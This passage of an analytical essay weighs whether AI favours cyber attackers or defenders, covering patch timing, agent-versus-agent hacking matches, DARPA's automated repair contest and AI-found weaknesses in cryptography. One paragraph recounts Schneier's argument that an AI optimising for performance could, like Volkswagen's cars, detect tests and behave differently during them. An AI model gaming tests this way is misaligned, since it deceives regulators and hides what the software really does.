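| Chance of finding each flaw (x) | Patched system | Unpatched system | Average if 60% patch |
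|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 19.8 | 8.0 |

The average now peaks at 8.3 and barely falls in the last stage. The average obscures the effect of patching, which is visible in the first two columns of results. Patching makes little difference when both sides are bad at finding flaws, but when both are very good at it, an organisation that doesn't patch has about a hundred times as many usable flaws as one that does.

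Unpatched systems may be more vulnerable than the table suggests. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and if AI makes it easy to work backwards from the patch to an exploit, they can also use the flaws that defenders found. At x = 0.5, an unpatched system would then have 15 usable flaws instead of 10.

Murphy and Stone argue that a large share of companies are what they call trailing-edge organisations, meaning firms that depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes that defenders respond to the threat by investing more, but Murphy and Stone point out that many firms tend to do so only after an attack has succeeded.

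This neglect may have been a reasonable risk while small, obscure firms were not worth a skilled attacker's time. Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower the cost of each try, c in the profit formula, and so make these firms worth attacking. They also expect it to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, so even a firm that caught up with today's best practice could still be too slow.

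The British figure is weaker evidence than it first appears because it counts firms that have a policy, and a firm without one may still use laptops that update automatically. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that some security trickles down to people who use Apple's devices or Google's infrastructure. A 2026 commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that strong protection for the largest companies will not trickle down to county water utilities and regional hospitals, and predicts that their systems will stay unpatched for years. Both accounts can be right about different software, since a hospital's phones may be up to date while its laboratory system is ten years old.

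Large organisations sometimes patch late because they test updates first, since a bad one can bring down the systems they depend on. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. One argument for the attacker's advantage is that "Defense requires reliability". An attacker whose AI-written exploit crashes has usually lost only one attempt, but a hospital whose AI-written patch crashes may lose access to its records. Writing patches faster with AI therefore helps defenders less than it might, unless AI also speeds up the testing.

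Lohn lists 44 ways he expects AI to affect the balance or character of cyber conflict. Some favour attackers. AI will probably leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones, and it may speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities. But it may also help engineers design less vulnerable systems. Lohn also counts defenders' ability to observe their own networks as an advantage, and AI that monitors for odd behaviour would strengthen that advantage.

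He considered several degrees of AI progress, from the status quo to systems that overcome what now look like hard limits, and several degrees of control over who can use them. He concluded that the subject has too many aspects for a single answer, and he called his individual assessments preliminary. Counting the effects on each side would not show whether AI favours attack or defence, because one large effect can outweigh many small ones.

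### Where repair is slower still

Because some devices never receive a patch, Schneier and Raghavan separated systems by how easily people can patch them and how easily they can check whether a suspected flaw is real. A web application in the cloud is easy to patch and easy to check. Flaws in fridges and industrial machines may be easy to find and confirm but hard or impossible to remove. In large distributed systems, real flaws are hard to tell from false alarms. For devices that nobody can patch, they recommended a restrictive, regularly updated firewall so that fewer attackers can reach the flaws.

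Cars, planes and medical devices come from an older engineering tradition, which Schneier summed up as "Get it right the first time" in *Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm*, an excerpt from his book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*. Engineers in these fields rely on rigorous testing, certification and licensing before a product goes on sale. This approach suits networked machines much less well than machines whose hazards stay the same for 20 years, because better AI may find flaws in a networked machine long after testing ends.

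Biology differs from software for both attackers and defenders. Murphy and Stone note that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, whereas a cyberattack requires only a laptop, so attackers are likely to gain less from AI alone. But defenders are also slower, because a vaccine has to be developed, tested in trials and manufactured, then given to people one at a time. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work. Their second condition looks hard to meet if defenders need a separate countermeasure for every pathogen, and easier if they can use measures that work against many, such as filtering indoor air.

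Laws may be the slowest of all to repair. Schneier regards the tax code as a kind of program, in which loopholes are vulnerabilities and avoidance schemes are exploits. In his May essay on Mythos, he wrote that a software company can issue a patch within days, but a country generally takes years to amend its tax code, and lobbyists work to keep the loopholes open. The carried interest loophole in American tax law has survived for decades although several administrations have tried to close it. Some of the people with influence over the repair profit from the flaw, so the delay has little to do with procurement or training. The attackers here are the wealthy clients of banks and law firms, unlike the nimble outsiders in Schneier's bank robber story.

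In the toy model, a legislature that closes no loopholes leaves all 20x of them usable, so better searching always helps the attacker, however good the search already is. There is already some evidence that AI can do this searching. In *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), Schneier quoted researchers who had used language models to find a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law that, as far as they knew, nobody had recorded before.

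However, someone who finds a legal loophole may not be able to use it. Unlike a computer, which carries out whatever instructions an exploit gives it, a judge can decide that a scheme defeats the purpose of a law and refuse to allow it. The German researchers themselves say that courts absorb most exploits through interpretation. This kind of defence works whichever route the attacker takes, but courts are slow and somebody has to bring a case. If AI makes legal reasoning cheap, the courts may face far more schemes than they can hear.

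Schneier was more worried about loopholes that nobody sets out to find. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, a talk he gave at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026 and published that November, he recalled that Volkswagen's engineers had programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. The fraud lasted for years because it is hard to tell what software is doing. He argued that an AI system told to maximise performance and pass the tests might hit on the same trick, and that its programmers would be pleased with the result. There is no attacker in the usual sense, because nobody is trying to defeat the rules, but the regulators are still worse off and cannot start fixing the problem until somebody notices it.

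## Evidence from tests, real systems and cryptography

To tell which side AI favours, researchers would need to know who finds each flaw first, how soon after its disclosure attackers have an exploit and owners install a patch, and how much attacks cost their victims. They can't work this out from the number of flaws AI finds, because the same discovery can lead to a repair or a break-in.

A firm's exposure depends mainly on the gap between the two delays. Suppose a firm installs a patch 30 days after a flaw becomes public. If attackers need 21 days to build an exploit, roughly the average that Murphy and Stone cite, the firm is exposed for nine days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the firm is exposed for 29 days, and it would have to install the patch by the tenth day to keep its exposure to nine. Losses would be the best measure, but data on them are slow to collect because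 firms may discover a break-in late and have reasons to keep quiet about it.

### AI agents that attack and defend

Experiments can compare how well the same AI attacks and defends. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent had only the address of its target.

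Two teams per match gave 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence:

| Result | Number of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders' lead disappears in the third row because 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw did not keep their services fully available. Sometimes the patch itself caused the outage, and sometimes the agent damaged something else, such as the settings for remote login. Teams lost points for outages. Of the 11 matches with a winner, only three were decided by what an attacker had captured, and the other eight went to the team that had kept its services running more reliably, so Lohn's argument that defence requires reliability applied even in a 15-minute game.

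Comparing the first two rows makes the defenders look better than they were, since a machine with one patched flaw may have others. The last row makes them look worse than they were, because a defender who patched nothing fails even if nobody broke in. Nobody broke into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven of those had a defender who met every condition. The other 26 escaped anyway, which suggests that the attacking agents were not very good. Newer models would probably attack and defend better, and a test of one mid-2025 model can't show which skill improves faster.

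Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the break-in rate and either of the stricter measures of defence. They present this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers, but it is weak evidence because there were so few matches. The break-in rate was 13 percentage points higher than the strictest defence rate, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 4 points in the defenders' favour to 30 points in the attackers' favour. Two of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents.

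### DARPA's contest for automatic repair

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025, tested only defence, but on much larger programs. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that could find and patch flaws in real open-source projects. For the final, the organisers planted flaws in software totalling 54 million lines of code.

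Published results from the AI Cyber Challenge final differ. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the final, reports that teams found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the number of planted flaws to 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%. In one place, the DARPA page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but it is a share of all the planted flaws. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

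These totals combine the work of seven teams, so a company using only one of the systems should expect to find fewer flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The results in the final were much better, although the two rounds used different software. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152.

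The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, one of which the software's maintainers discovered and patched in parallel. The teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws in Java programs, but none for the six real flaws in C programs. Although the contest rewarded repair, the teams patched fewer flaws than they found, and the gap was wider for real flaws than for planted ones.

A patch takes 45 minutes to write, but much of the delay comes after that. An official from the health research agency that co-funded the contest told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*) that American health care takes 491 days on average to patch software. If 30 of those days were spent waiting for the developer to write the patch, an instant patch would still leave a hospital exposed for 461 days.

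### Flaws and attacks in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, people were finding flaws in real software at a rate that surprised even Schneier. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026), which he posted in November, quoted an X user who wrote that 3% of all "critical" software flaws ever recorded were found in the past month. The user expected about 100,000 more flaws of all kinds in a year, which would add about 26% to the all-time total. Schneier's only comment was that it was "a new world out there".

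The user doesn't name a database, and the numbers are hard to reconcile. If 100,000 more flaws amount to a 26% increase, the existing total is about 385,000. But 3% a month comes to 36% a year, so either critical flaws are accumulating faster than the rest or the user mixed two different counts. Whether a flaw counts as "critical" also depends on who rates it. The figures are better treated as a sign of a sharp rise than as a measurement.

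Even an exact count would not show whether attackers or defenders benefit, because databases include only flaws that defenders can learn about, not those that attackers find and keep secret. One reader of Schneier's blog saw the figures as good news, arguing that the flaws had probably always existed and that people were now fixing them faster than ever. That is true for owners who install the patches, but publication also helps attackers find flaws in systems that remain unpatched.

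There is less information about attacks. The International AI Safety Report is a review of research by independent experts, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries. Its February 2026 edition reported growing evidence that attackers, including groups associated with governments, use AI in real operations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report attributes this evidence to security analyses by AI companies, which can monitor how customers use the companies' own models but not how people use open models on private computers. Evidence that attackers use AI does not establish that it has made attacks faster, larger or more frequent.

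Companies and governments have mostly offered forecasts. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

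The letter also describes an opportunity, a "defenders' window", to fix weaknesses that have built up over years, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). This would reverse Schneier's bank robber story, because the police would get the car first. AI companies can give defenders a temporary head start by restricting access. Days after the letter, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A head start of a few months is much more useful to a company that patches within weeks than to a hospital that takes 491 days.

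### Why cryptography seemed safe for defenders

Schneier has long held that the mathematics of cryptography favours defenders. If the only way to break a cipher is to try every key, each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the user's. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key. If computers became a billion times faster, adding 30 bits to the key would cancel the gain. The standard cipher AES scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so the longer key takes the user about 40% more work and makes the attacker's search 2^128 times longer.

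Attackers who find a mathematical shortcut do not have to try every key. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on a weakened version of AES and on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. The attacks did not affect any system in use.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026). The AES attack worked on seven rounds and modestly improved on one from 2013. It would still take 2^89 operations, and the attacker would first have to get 2^105 messages of their own choosing encrypted under the victim's key. He considered the HAWK attack far more serious because it roughly halved the number of bits of security. That attack applied known tools more thoroughly, which is work that suits AI,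 and used no fundamentally new mathematics.

Halving the bits of security cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. If a shortcut reduced 128 bits of security to 64, the machine in the earlier example would finish in about 107 days instead of five billion billion years. Doubling the key size would restore the margin, so Schneier's argument still holds for a shortcut of this kind, but HAWK would lose the efficiency that was the main reason to use it.

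Other shortcuts would defeat the argument entirely. If the attacker's work grew only with the cube of the key length, doubling the length would multiply that work by eight instead of squaring it. In RSA, a widely used older system, doubling the key length also makes the user's calculations with the secret key roughly eight times slower, so longer keys would no longer give the defender any advantage.

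In July, Green mainly contrasted two families of cryptography. In symmetric ciphers such as AES, both sides share one secret key, and the designers deliberately make the scrambling messy and hard to untangle. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, but it needs a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse without a hidden key. Cryptographers know only a handful of suitable calculations, and Green thought too few people had studied them to rule out better attacks. He was still fairly hopeful, because the world was already replacing its public-key algorithms and could test the new ones with AI before relying on them.

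Schneier wrote in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026) that Green had become rather pessimistic about both families by October. Schneier disagreed, saying that he had more faith in cryptographers' habit of over-engineering and was still writing up his reasons. For example, an attack on seven rounds of AES leaves at least three to spare. A reader asked whether such a margin protects only against gradual improvements or also against a new idea. The evidence for Schneier's view is strongest for gradual improvements. Public-key systems get their margin from longer keys, which help only if the attacker's shortcut is limited.

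Another commenter pointed out that a cryptographic system is much more than its algorithm. Early AES programs leaked secrets through the time they took to run, however strong the algorithm was. Flaws like these are ordinary software bugs that patches can fix.

### The announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography behind internet security. The weaknesses had always been there, but nobody had publicly reported them. The companies had reported them to the American government, and said that they posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum cryptography standards, which specify public-key algorithms designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

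The companies did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also did not say how much computation an attack would take, which would show whether longer keys could solve the problem. Their advice to switch to post-quantum algorithms suggests that the weaknesses are in today's public-key systems, the family Green had worried about in July, but they did not confirm this in the statement.

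*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. Two days before the companies' statement, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both accounts can be true, because a weakness can make an attack much easier but still impractical.

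As far as is publicly known, defenders found these weaknesses first. But the companies promptly told the American government, whose National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Nobody outside such agencies can tell whether another government already knew.

### Replacing the algorithms

A weakness in a widely used algorithm is a class break on a very large scale, and a single patch can't remove it because both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm. NSA (2026) guidance is that operators of sensitive American networks should start with an inventory of everywhere they rely on cryptography, then assess the risks and check whether their suppliers are ready. Some devices use an algorithm built into their hardware to check whether their software is genuine. Owners may be unable to update these devices and have to buy new ones.

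Switching algorithms also does nothing to protect messages that attackers have already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted data to read once they could. Suppose a government sends a message in 2026 that must stay secret until 2041, and switches algorithms in 2030. If an attacker who recorded the message learns to break the old algorithm in 2035, they can read it six years too early, even though the switch protects messages sent after 2030.

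The deadlines vary widely. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027, and Google has set itself a target of 2029. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the American federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain kept its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030. According to Whitehouse, about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and people with automatic updates would get it without doing anything. The 70% figure doesn't measure the share of systems protected, because a few large services carry a great deal of traffic and an old industrial controller carries hardly any.

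Defenders may eventually need to replace the new algorithms too. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards. The company said this was not a practical break, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026), the American agency that issued the standards, assessed the research and remained confident in the standards' security.

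If everyone moves to the same two standards, a shortcut discovered later would again affect everyone at once. The NCSC therefore recommends what it calls cryptographic agility, which means designing systems so that their owners can change algorithms without rebuilding them. The NSA asks buyers to ensure that new equipment has enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. Agility shortens the next replacement, but owners have to build it in before anyone knows which algorithm will fail.
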